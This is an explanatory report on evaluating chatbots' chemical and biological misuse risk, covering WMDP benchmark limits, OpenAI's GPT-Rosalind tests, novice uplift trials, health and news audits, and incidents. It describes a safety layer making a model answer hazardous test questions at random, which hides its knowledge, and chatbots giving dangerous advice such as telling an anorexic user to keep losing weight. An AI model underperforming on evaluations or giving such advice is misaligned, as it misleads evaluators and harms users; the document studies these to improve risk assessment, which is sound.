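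The 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues) doesn't settle the matter, because it updates five of the original seven risk areas, including cyber offence and self-replication, but not biological and chemical risk. More recent chemistry scores come from other developers. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 76.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 65.9% for Qwen3-Coder and 64.6% for Code World Model, all open-weight models. These scores fall within the range that Shanghai AI Laboratory found a year earlier.

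Two of the four models are specialised in programming, yet both beat the expert baseline in chemistry by more than 20 points. A high WMDP chemistry score evidently doesn't require specialised training in chemistry, and probably comes from broad pretraining on public text.

### From a high score to real danger

The expert baseline is a weak reference point. It comes from two people who answered without outside resources, and chemistry is so broad that a specialist in one branch may know little about another. A model that scores above 43.3% recalled more than those two experts did on those 408 questions, but that doesn't show it has an advantage over a person with a search engine, which is the comparison needed to measure uplift.

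Saturation is another problem, because a test that nearly every model passes can no longer identify the dangerous ones. If beating the experts were a sign of danger, an 8-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer would already count as dangerous. The benchmark is also too small to rank the top models. With 408 questions, chance moves a score by about four points in either direction, so the top three chemistry scores in 2025 (79.4%, 78.9% and 77.2%) are statistically indistinguishable.

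The multiple-choice format also helps the models. A model that truly knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest will score

k + (1 − k) / 4

Code World Model's 64.6% would then mean that it answered about 53% of the questions without guessing. If it could rule out two wrong options on each of the remaining questions, perhaps because they were badly worded or obviously off the subject, it would be guessing between two options instead of four, and the same score would mean that it answered only 29% without guessing. Testers can't distinguish these cases using the score alone, but they could check by hiding the question and showing only the options, since a model that still scores well above 25% must be using cues in the answers.

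OpenAI had a similar problem in mind when it rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. Models had to answer the new version in their own words, without the four options, which an attacker wouldn't have either. OpenAI describes this version as harder and more realistic.

The table shows the gap between knowledge and skill most clearly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 70B scored almost the same on WMDP's biology questions, 83.0% and 83.2%, but Claude found the mistake in 44.6% of the faulty protocols and Llama in 3.6%. Judged by WMDP alone, the two models would have seemed equally dangerous, although Claude was about 12 times as successful at the task that experts expect to matter most for novices.

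The protocol test has limits too. Another language model marks the answers, and finding a planted mistake on paper is easier than noticing one at the bench, where the cause may be a contaminated bottle or an unsteady hand. Still, the test measures something much closer to the kind of help described in the argument that specialised models could be dangerous.

Shanghai AI Laboratory ran no equivalent test in chemistry. Its chemistry tests cover knowledge, toxicity prediction and refusal. The closest public evidence on practical chemistry is Onepot AI's test of reaction outcomes, on which chatbots did at best modestly better than chance, although they are good at written problems about molecules. WMDP chemistry scores therefore probably overstate how much chatbots could help in a laboratory.

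A low score can also be misleading. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) introduces a safety layer called SciGuard and tests it on WMDP. SciGuard's instructions told the model to choose an answer at random whenever a question might involve hazardous information. The chemistry score fell, and the paper presents this as a sign of stronger resistance to misuse. But the model still had the knowledge. The test measured whether it followed the instruction, and anyone running the model without SciGuard would get its original accuracy back.

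Seemingly minor test settings also change results. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original run had allowed web search, but the comparison models' runs had not. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that a higher WMDP score does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability, because the test doesn't require a model to apply its knowledge to a multi-step task.

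These objections limit what a high score on a proxy benchmark proves, but low scores are still useful for ruling out danger. A model that scores near 25% when testers compare the probabilities it assigns to the answers probably lacks the knowledge to help much. Only trials in which people try to do the work with and without a chatbot measure uplift directly.

### GPT-Rosalind's risk tests

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be. In biology and chemistry, the "High" level is for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" is for one that could help an expert create a dangerous new one. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 met the High threshold and fell below Critical. OpenAI gave it six tests:

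- 108 short-answer questions on published laboratory protocols that contain serious errors;
- 156 questions on 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online;
- multiple-choice questions on practical know-how, written to be obscure to anyone outside the field;
- questions about failed virology experiments, some with more than one right answer;
- choosing, from five similar proteins, the one that binds to a given target;
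- designing DNA sequences, with a free program as the standard to beat.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except the one on virology. On DNA design, it beat the free program far less often than the 80% OpenAI had set as its threshold. For the protein test, OpenAI set the level of concern at 50% correct, reasoning that one unreliable step can hold back a whole project.

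All six tests are about biology, although the category is called "Biological and Chemical". The eight tests listed under the same heading in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) are biological too. OpenAI's High rating is therefore weak evidence about chemical weapons.

### Specialisation or general capability

OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.5 as High, so the specialised training of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 raised some scores within that level but did not move the model into it. OpenAI says that it did not train the model specifically on virology or on creating biological threats. In these areas, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 Pro, a general model that uses roughly ten times as much computing power per answer. On the tests closest to misuse, more computing power therefore helped more than the additional life-sciences data.

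GPT-Rosalind-6, released on October 30, 2026, allows a cleaner comparison. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model at the time of Astra's release, and that OpenAI gave it no extra training data or fine-tuning. It differs in what it will answer and who may use it. The new model nevertheless scored far above its specialised predecessor on OpenAI's tests of useful work:

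| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (extra life-sciences training) | GPT-Rosalind-6 (no extra training) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 28.9% | 49.6% |
| Analysis of genomic data | 16.7% | 37.7% |
| Tasks written by working scientists | 44.0% | 61.3% |

One generation of general progress thus improved results more than specialised training did. OpenAI ran these tests itself with the largest reasoning budget it tried, and the genomics set-up differed from the one customers use. GPT-6 Astra's ordinary training may also have included a good deal of biology and chemistry, in which case some of the gain would come from better data in those fields, even though it is not a specialised model.

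The know-how questions, which OpenAI wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, show the effect of looser refusals. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of them and got 78.3% right, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% and got 63.3% right. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model answered gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra, so the two were about equally accurate when they answered. These figures are approximate because OpenAI scored the most common of 32 attempts at each question. GPT-Rosalind-6 leads by 15 points because it refused less often, as one would expect of two models with the same parameters.

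OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to estimate knowledge that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on it, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. With the same adjustment, it passed the High thresholds on three of four tests.

OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, a later general model, also places both versions at High for biology and chemistry, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A specialised chatbot would therefore give someone seeking dangerous help little knowledge that a leading general one lacks. The specialised version is riskier mainly because it answers more questions, so vetting its users matters more than its training data.

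This conclusion applies to chatbots built on the strongest general models. Small models trained for a single task, such as the 2022 drug-design program or the retrosynthesis model that outscored the far larger DeepSeek-V3, instead need a user who can frame the problem and judge the output, so for now they help trained people most. An agent that could do both would make these tools useful to untrained people too.

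## Trials that measure whether chatbots help novices

Two biology trials that appeared in February 2026 directly measured how much chatbots help novices, and their results seem to conflict. In the laboratory trial, chatbots made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the work. In the computer-based trial, novices with chatbots solved biology problems correctly more than three times as often as novices without them.

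### How an uplift trial works

The researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use chatbots and the web, and the control group can use only the web. If volunteers chose their own group, the most enthusiastic might all pick the chatbots, and the researchers would then mistake the effect of enthusiasm for the effect of the chatbots. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups.

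The control group has web access because a real attacker would too. But keeping the control group away from AI is difficult, partly because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting this kind of test, warns that participants who know each other or share a room may also pass on information. If the control group benefits from a chatbot second-hand, the trial will underestimate the uplift.

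Before the trial starts, the researchers choose its main endpoint, the result on which they will compare the groups. They usually register it publicly so that they can't later choose whichever result looks most striking. Finishing a whole project is closer to the real concern than finishing one step, but few novices manage it.

The number of participants determines the trial's statistical power, which is the probability that it will detect a difference that really exists. For a 90% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

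n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate with the web and p₂ is the success rate with chatbots. If chatbots double the rate from 20% to 40%, 86 people per group are enough. If they double it from 7% to 14%, each group needs about 330. A trial of a very hard task can therefore easily miss a large relative improvement.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All participants had four hours of training in using chatbots before being randomly assigned, 77 to the chatbot group and 76 to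 the web group.

The participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they chose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring very small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they stand in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the organisers used only low-risk materials. The people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

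The chatbot group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers, which block dangerous conversations, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the safeguards worked.

The main endpoint was success at all three core tasks (cells, cloning and virus production). In the chatbot group, 5.2% of participants succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the web group. The p-value was 0.759, so if chatbots made no difference, the chatbot group would do at least this well by chance about 76% of the time.

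Those percentages represent four of 77 people in the chatbot group and five of 76 in the web group. The chatbot group would have needed 13 finishers for the difference to be significant by the researchers' own test, so even ten finishers, double the web group's number, would not have been a significant result.

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the web group and 40.4% of the chatbot group would finish, in which case about 75 people per group would have been enough. The web group's success rate was lower than that, and at the observed rate they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The main endpoint is therefore good evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but it can't rule out a doubling of the odds.

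The individual tasks had more successes to compare. The table shows how many people succeeded at each one, calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Chatbot group (77 people) | Web group (76 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 0.329 |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 0.192 |
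| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 0.290 |

The chatbot group did better on every task except cloning, but none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the chatbot group also finished that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant (51 of 64 against 40 of 64). That comparison is weaker evidence because it leaves out people who dropped out, and having a chatbot may have affected who did.

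Cloning also explains why the smaller gains elsewhere did not show up in the main endpoint. Only 12 people in the chatbot group succeeded at cloning, so at most 12 could have finished all three core tasks, and a significant result required 13.

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. On 21 of them, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate than the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the same people attempted every task. A few unusually capable people in one group could therefore put it ahead on many steps.

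After collecting the results, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model, which combines mild starting assumptions with the data to give a range of plausible effects. They analysed all five tasks together and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that chatbots multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. If 12% of people succeed at a task with the web alone, about 17% would succeed with chatbots, with a 95% range of 9% to 31%.

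This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, and it suggests modest uplift. But the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance, and five tasks provide limited evidence of how chatbots would affect performance on other tasks.

### Why the chatbots did not help more

The trial supports the idea that errors limit a chatbot's usefulness to novices. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for cloning, so although the chatbot group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the web group, it requested the correct ones at a similar rate. An expert might have noticed the mistakes. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems with specialised biological training that make fewer errors in sequence analysis. Such a system might have helped more with the task that stopped most participants.

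Part of the difficulty was using the chatbots well. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, which might have helped a model diagnose problems with their cells. People who used chatbots more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, chatbot users became less convinced that the chatbots were helping them, while the web group became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

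### Biology problems on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Most of the researchers were at Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services to AI developers, or at SecureBio. All participants could search the web, and one group could also use several chatbots at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had 1.5 to 13 hours for each task.

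The trial had two parts. In the first, ten people, mostly from fields such as English, communications and psychology, answered written questions, alternating between working with and without chatbots. In the second, 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience were each randomly assigned to one group and did coding tasks. The first part compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability between participants, but it isn't random assignment. Under the researchers' plan, those ten people would supply nearly 400 answers, so the result depends heavily on how they used chatbots.

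Chatbots raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, about a 3.4-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% with only the web and 27.7% with chatbots. On a test about handling human pathogens, they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. The scores are low partly because participants had to select every correct statement from a list. Blind guessing on a list of five statements would succeed about 3% of the time, so novices with only the web did little better than guessing on the virology test.

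Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts scored 22.2% on virology and 31.0% on human pathogens, and they did better than the novices only on molecular biology, with 32.5% against 25.3%. The conditions favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes and could use the web but no chatbots. The results are strong evidence that chatbots can make up for missing knowledge on written questions, but not that a novice with a chatbot equals an expert who has the same time and tools.

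Chatbots gave no advantage on one task, designing a virus on paper. The web group scored 58% and the chatbot group 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Only for this task, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which they suggest removed the need to search for it. If so, much of the chatbots' value in the other tasks may lie in finding and selecting information. The evidence for this is thin, because the task's instructions also left out a required section by mistake.

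Participants often did worse than the chatbots did alone. On molecular biology, the best model by itself scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using such models. Most participants tried to verify the answers, and about half were unsure what to do when different chatbots disagreed, so they may have rejected some correct advice. Novices with chatbots were also overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the web group.

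### Why the two trials point different ways

The two trials conflict less than they appear to, because their results were published on different scales. On the computer trial's scale, the laboratory trial's largest effect, on growing cells, is an odds ratio of about 1.8. That is well below the computer trial's 4.16 and also below the bottom of its interval, so a gap between the trials remains.

The main reason is probably that the chatbot could produce the finished product in the computer trial. A novice could complete the task by copying a correct answer into a form. In the laboratory, the novice had to turn the advice into careful movements, keep cells alive for days and notice when something had gone wrong. A mistake in the laboratory can also spoil several days of work, whereas a wrong test answer loses only one point. Hong and colleagues argue that novices often lack the knowledge to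 recognise a wrong or incomplete reply or to ask a useful follow-up question.

The computer trial scored each question separately, so it could record many small gains, while the main laboratory endpoint required success at three difficult tasks in a row. Some participants in the computer trial had experience evaluating chatbots and writing prompts for them, whereas the laboratory participants had a four-hour course.

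Molecular biology was the only subject on the written test in which experts still beat the assisted novices, and cloning was the only laboratory task in which the chatbot group did slightly worse. Both results are consistent with 2025 models being weak at precise work with DNA, though a written test and a practical task may be hard for different reasons.

### Earlier trials and newer models

Earlier trials mostly tested planning and finding information. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) summarises two of the best known, both from 2024. OpenAI gave 100 participants tasks related to creating a biological threat and found that GPT-4 improved accuracy slightly at most, and the improvement was not statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, had participants play attackers and found that plans written with a language model were not significantly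 more viable than plans written without one.

Later trials by AI companies gave different results. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's internal trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift for novices on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, and this result contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very few participants, sometimes only eight to ten. One lucky or skilled participant can change the result of a trial that small.

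Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory used a version of ChatGPT supplied by OpenAI in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Hong and colleagues count this study among the few earlier ones with hands-on work. They describe these studies as small pilots, short studies or both.

There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. The leading models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so the laboratory result may underestimate what a novice could do now. But uplift may not have risen as fast as test scores, because the mid-2025 models also did well on biology tests and helped novices only modestly in the laboratory.

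Companies release new models faster than researchers can complete such trials. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, writes in an article for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that companies released four leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it full-time for more than a year. He proposes running a large trial about twice a year to check whether faster tests are still a good guide to real uplift. He adds that this would not work for open-weight models, because the developer must be able to strengthen the safeguards after release if a trial gives worrying results.

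Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted that 12% of the web group and 27% of the chatbot group in the laboratory trial would finish the core tasks, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and the chatbots' help. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future trial found that chatbots made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate this with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently expected risk to rise less than laboratory skill. Even the laboratory trial left out several obstacles, since its organisers supplied the materials and equipment.

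### Do the results carry over to chemistry and physics?

All of these trials tested biology, and similar public evidence from chemistry or physics is scarce at best. Active Site says its method could in future cover practical skills such as chemical synthesis.

Some of the findings probably carry over to chemistry. Chemistry novices also have to turn written advice into physical technique and may not recognise a wrong answer. Chatbots can answer many textbook chemistry questions but do little better than chance at predicting whether a reaction will work, so a gap between written answers and practical results seems at least as likely in chemistry as in biology.

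The size of the uplift is much harder to transfer from biology to chemistry. Cells multiply, so a novice who makes a mistake can often start again from a small stock, and participants in the laboratory trial had unlimited attempts. A failed chemical reaction uses up its ingredients and may injure the novice, so advice after a failure is less useful and getting the first attempt right matters more. Uplift in a chemistry trial could be larger or smaller than in the biology trial, and the organisers would have to use harmless reactions, which may differ in difficulty from the dangerous ones.

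The results are even less informative about nuclear weapons, where the main barriers are controlled materials and secret engineering. A trial could test whether chatbots help novices build a simple radiation detector or solve written problems in nuclear physics, but a positive result would be little evidence that chatbots help novices overcome those barriers.

### Novices or experts

Some critics think these trials study the wrong people. An expert knows what to ask and can spot a bad answer, so as models improve, they should help experts before novices. By the time a trial detects uplift among undergraduates, experts may have benefited for years. On this view, a developer who waits for evidence of novice uplift before adding safeguards will act too late. Some past attackers had scientific training, and a person who lacks only one piece of a project may gain more from a chatbot than someone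 who lacks nearly all of them.

The most common reply is that novices far outnumber specialists. Suppose a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 specialists, and one person in a million in each group would try to cause mass harm. On average, there would be 100 untrained attackers and 0.1 specialist attackers. If chatbots raise each untrained attacker's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, they add 0.01 expected successes (100 × 0.0001). To add as many among specialists, they would have to raise each specialist attacker's chance by 10 percentage points (0.1 × 0.1).

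These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. Novices matter more than experts if chatbot advice can give them even a tiny chance of completing a project that was previously impossible for them, and experts matter more if even very good advice leaves novices with no real chance. The laboratory trial fits the second view better for mid-2025 models, since very few novices finished even the simplified tasks with everything supplied. The calculation also assumes specialists are as likely as anyone else to want to cause harm, which nobody has established.

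Another reply is that even a dangerous expert gains little from help with a project they could already complete. The benefit may be greatest for people between novice and expert, such as chemistry or biology graduates who have good general skills but know little about the particular technique they need. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much chatbots helped with growing cells, but they had excluded everyone with more than two weeks of relevant practice, so they could compare only complete beginners with near-beginners.

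Testing experts directly is harder. Righetti notes in the METR article that experts are more difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure. Experts also differ greatly, so two small random groups could be badly mismatched. One solution is to have each expert complete two tasks of similar difficulty, one with chatbots and one without, in random order. Each expert would then be compared with themselves. The researchers would still have to find pairs of equally hard tasks that challenge an expert without being dangerous.

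## Errors and misuse seen in public use

In public use, people choose their own questions and usually act on the answers without anyone watching, whereas in a trial researchers set the task and judge the result. Evidence about public use comes from audits, in which researchers put the same questions to several public chatbots and rate the answers, and from individual cases that reach doctors, police or journalists.

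### Health questions

In February 2025, a group led by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. *BMJ Open* published the results in April 2026, and BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) summarises them. Some questions were closed, often with one correct answer, while others were open and typically asked for a list. Two experts in each subject rated every answer as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead a layperson to harm or to an ineffective treatment.

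Half of the 250 answers were problematic, 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly (HealthDay, 2026). Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, while closed questions produced the other nine and most of the good answers (75 of 126). People rarely give a chatbot a list of options when they ask about their health, so a good score on a multiple-choice medical exam probably overstates how well it advises the public.

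The chatbots answered all but two of the 250 questions and added few caveats. Both refusals came from Meta AI. None of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list of references.

*BMJ Open*'s figure includes answers that were incomplete or that presented scientific and unscientific claims as equally credible, so it does not support the title of one article about the study, *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*. The researchers worded the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated the rate. Ordinary patients' questions seem to give somewhat lower rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues of four chatbots' answers to people seeking medical advice. The share of problematic answers ranged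 from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), and the share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% to 13%.

Accounts of the *BMJ Open* study differ on Grok's results. BMJ reports that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, whereas *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* gives 58% as the share that were problematic to any degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. The second version is more likely. The five chatbots gave 49 highly problematic answers in total. If 29 had come from Grok, leaving 20 for the other four, the researchers could hardly have concluded that the chatbots did not differ significantly. With 50 answers each, chance alone can move a score by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the ranking is weak evidence that one chatbot is more accurate than another.

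Newer chatbots have done better on a narrower subject. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, researchers collected 11 answers about a wrist injury from each of four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers (18.2%) contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity made no errors, but a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 answers right (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.09).

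Invented references have been more persistent. In the study of rosacea, a skin condition, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, which gives readers less information but also fewer false references.

### News, public services and elections

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of news questions in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the chatbot kept opinion separate from fact.

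At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and appeared in 31% of answers. Major errors of accuracy appeared in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other chatbot, mostly because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters' own journalists rated the answers, and the broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because chatbots compete with them for readers and reuse their reporting. But anyone can check whether an article supports the sentence that cites it.

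The 20% is the share of answers about current events that contained major factual errors, while *BMJ Open*'s 50% is the share of answers that might mislead a patient, so the two are not comparable. Neither rate would apply to chemistry questions.

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested chatbot models on a broader set of everyday facts. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, it used more than 22,000 prompts worded like citizens' questions, such as how to apply for a particular benefit. It concluded that popular models cannot give reliable information about public services such as health, taxes and benefits. The test used nearly 90 times as many prompts as the *BMJ Open* study, so chance plays little part in the result. It still covers only one country's rules, which change often.

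CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* reports that in 2026 chatbots avoided some of the obvious mistakes earlier models made about American elections, but still gave voters a less complete picture than state and local sources did. Omissions are harder for users to notice than false statements because nothing in the answer looks wrong.

### Why audits cannot trace an error to the training data

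None of these audits can show whether bad training data caused a particular error. The auditors see only the chatbot's answers, and the makers of the most popular chatbots do not publish their training data.

One error from the news audit shows how hard it is to trace a wrong answer to training data. ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025. The model may have relied on older training text that was correct when written. It may instead have searched the web and found an old page, or found a current page and failed to use it. Only the first explanation concerns training data. Auditors could narrow the possibilities by asking each question with web search on and again with it off.

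Even then they would not know why a model's memory was wrong. To find out, they would have to search the training data for the error, as researchers have searched the training data of open models for leaked exam questions. A better test would be to remove the suspect documents and retrain the model. Kandpal and colleagues did this for trivia questions, but only the developer could do it for a commercial chatbot, and it would be very expensive.

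The *BMJ Open* audit suggests a link between the chatbots' errors and their training data. It notes that chatbots learn from discussion forums and social media, and that the scientific text they learn from is typically limited to open papers, which make up 30–50% of published studies. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the audit did not test it, and the results by subject fit it only partly. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, which have much good published research, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Yet vaccines also attract much misinformation online. Developers may have taken special care with this sensitive subject in the later stages of training, which would produce the same pattern without any difference in the pretraining text.

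### Wrong answers that injured people, or could have

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury. A 60-year-old American man wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced his table salt with a bromide salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and soon began to hallucinate. The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which is now rare but was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide. He spent about three weeks in hospital and recovered.

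The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked an older version of the chatbot what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its reply. It noted that the context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The case therefore relies on the patient's own account and a partial reconstruction.

The answer was probably correct as chemistry, since bromide can replace chloride in some products that nobody eats. It became dangerous when the man applied it to food. The chatbot might have prevented this by asking what the substitute was for, but more accurate chemistry data would not have.

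A supermarket chain in New Zealand had a similar problem in 2023 with a chatbot that turned lists of ingredients into recipes. *AI Turns Deadly* reports that when a user entered household cleaning products, the chatbot returned a recipe that would have produced a lethal gas. The company then added a notice telling customers to use their own judgement before relying on any recipe. The user was presumably testing the chatbot, and there is no report of an injury. The underlying model may well have been able to say that the mixture was toxic if asked directly. But its task was to write a recipe from whatever the customer entered, so limiting the input to a list of permitted foods would have been a simpler remedy than better training data.

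*AI Turns Deadly* also describes a chatbot offered by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Users reported that it gave advice likely to make their illness worse, and that it told a person with anorexia to keep losing weight. Weight-loss advice is ordinary for many people but dangerous for those the chatbot was meant to serve. The charity withdrew it.

These cases prove that a chatbot's answer can contribute to an injury and that a widely available chatbot can produce dangerous advice, but they can't show how often either happens. Doctors publish case reports because the cases are unusual, and journalists choose the most striking failures. But a patient who follows bad advice may never mention the chatbot, and a doctor may not ask. So the published cases could be nearly all of the serious ones or a tiny fraction of them.

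### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas and slightly injured seven people. The driver, a serving American soldier, had shot himself just before the blast. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

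The records from these cases are good evidence that some attackers turn to chatbots for technical information, but much weaker evidence that the chatbots made a difference. The Las Vegas driver was an army special forces soldier whose training had presumably taught him more about weapons than most people know. In the Palm Springs case, prosecutors charged another man with supplying materials, which a chatbot cannot do.

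Chatbots will also turn up in more investigations because more people use them. Suppose 40% of adults regularly use a chatbot and attackers are no different. Investigators will then find chatbot use in the histories of about 40% of attackers, even if it helped none of them. To show that a chatbot mattered, an investigator would have to establish that it gave the attacker information he did not have, that he used it, and that he could not easily have found it elsewhere. Conversation logs can help with the first two points, but the third requires a comparison with other sources, such as search engines, which criminal investigators have little reason to make.

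A shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 raised the question of whether OpenAI should have warned the police. Mother Jones (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier for extensive discussion of gun violence and had chosen not to alert the authorities, which the company later confirmed. Victims and their families sued in April. Their claim that the attacker used ChatGPT to plan the shooting remains an allegation, but OpenAI's confirmation means that its monitoring had flagged the attacker's account before the shooting.

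### What hundreds of requests to ChatGPT amount to

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, starting in the summer of 2025. According to *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026), the newspaper's sources were current and former employees of the leading AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons.

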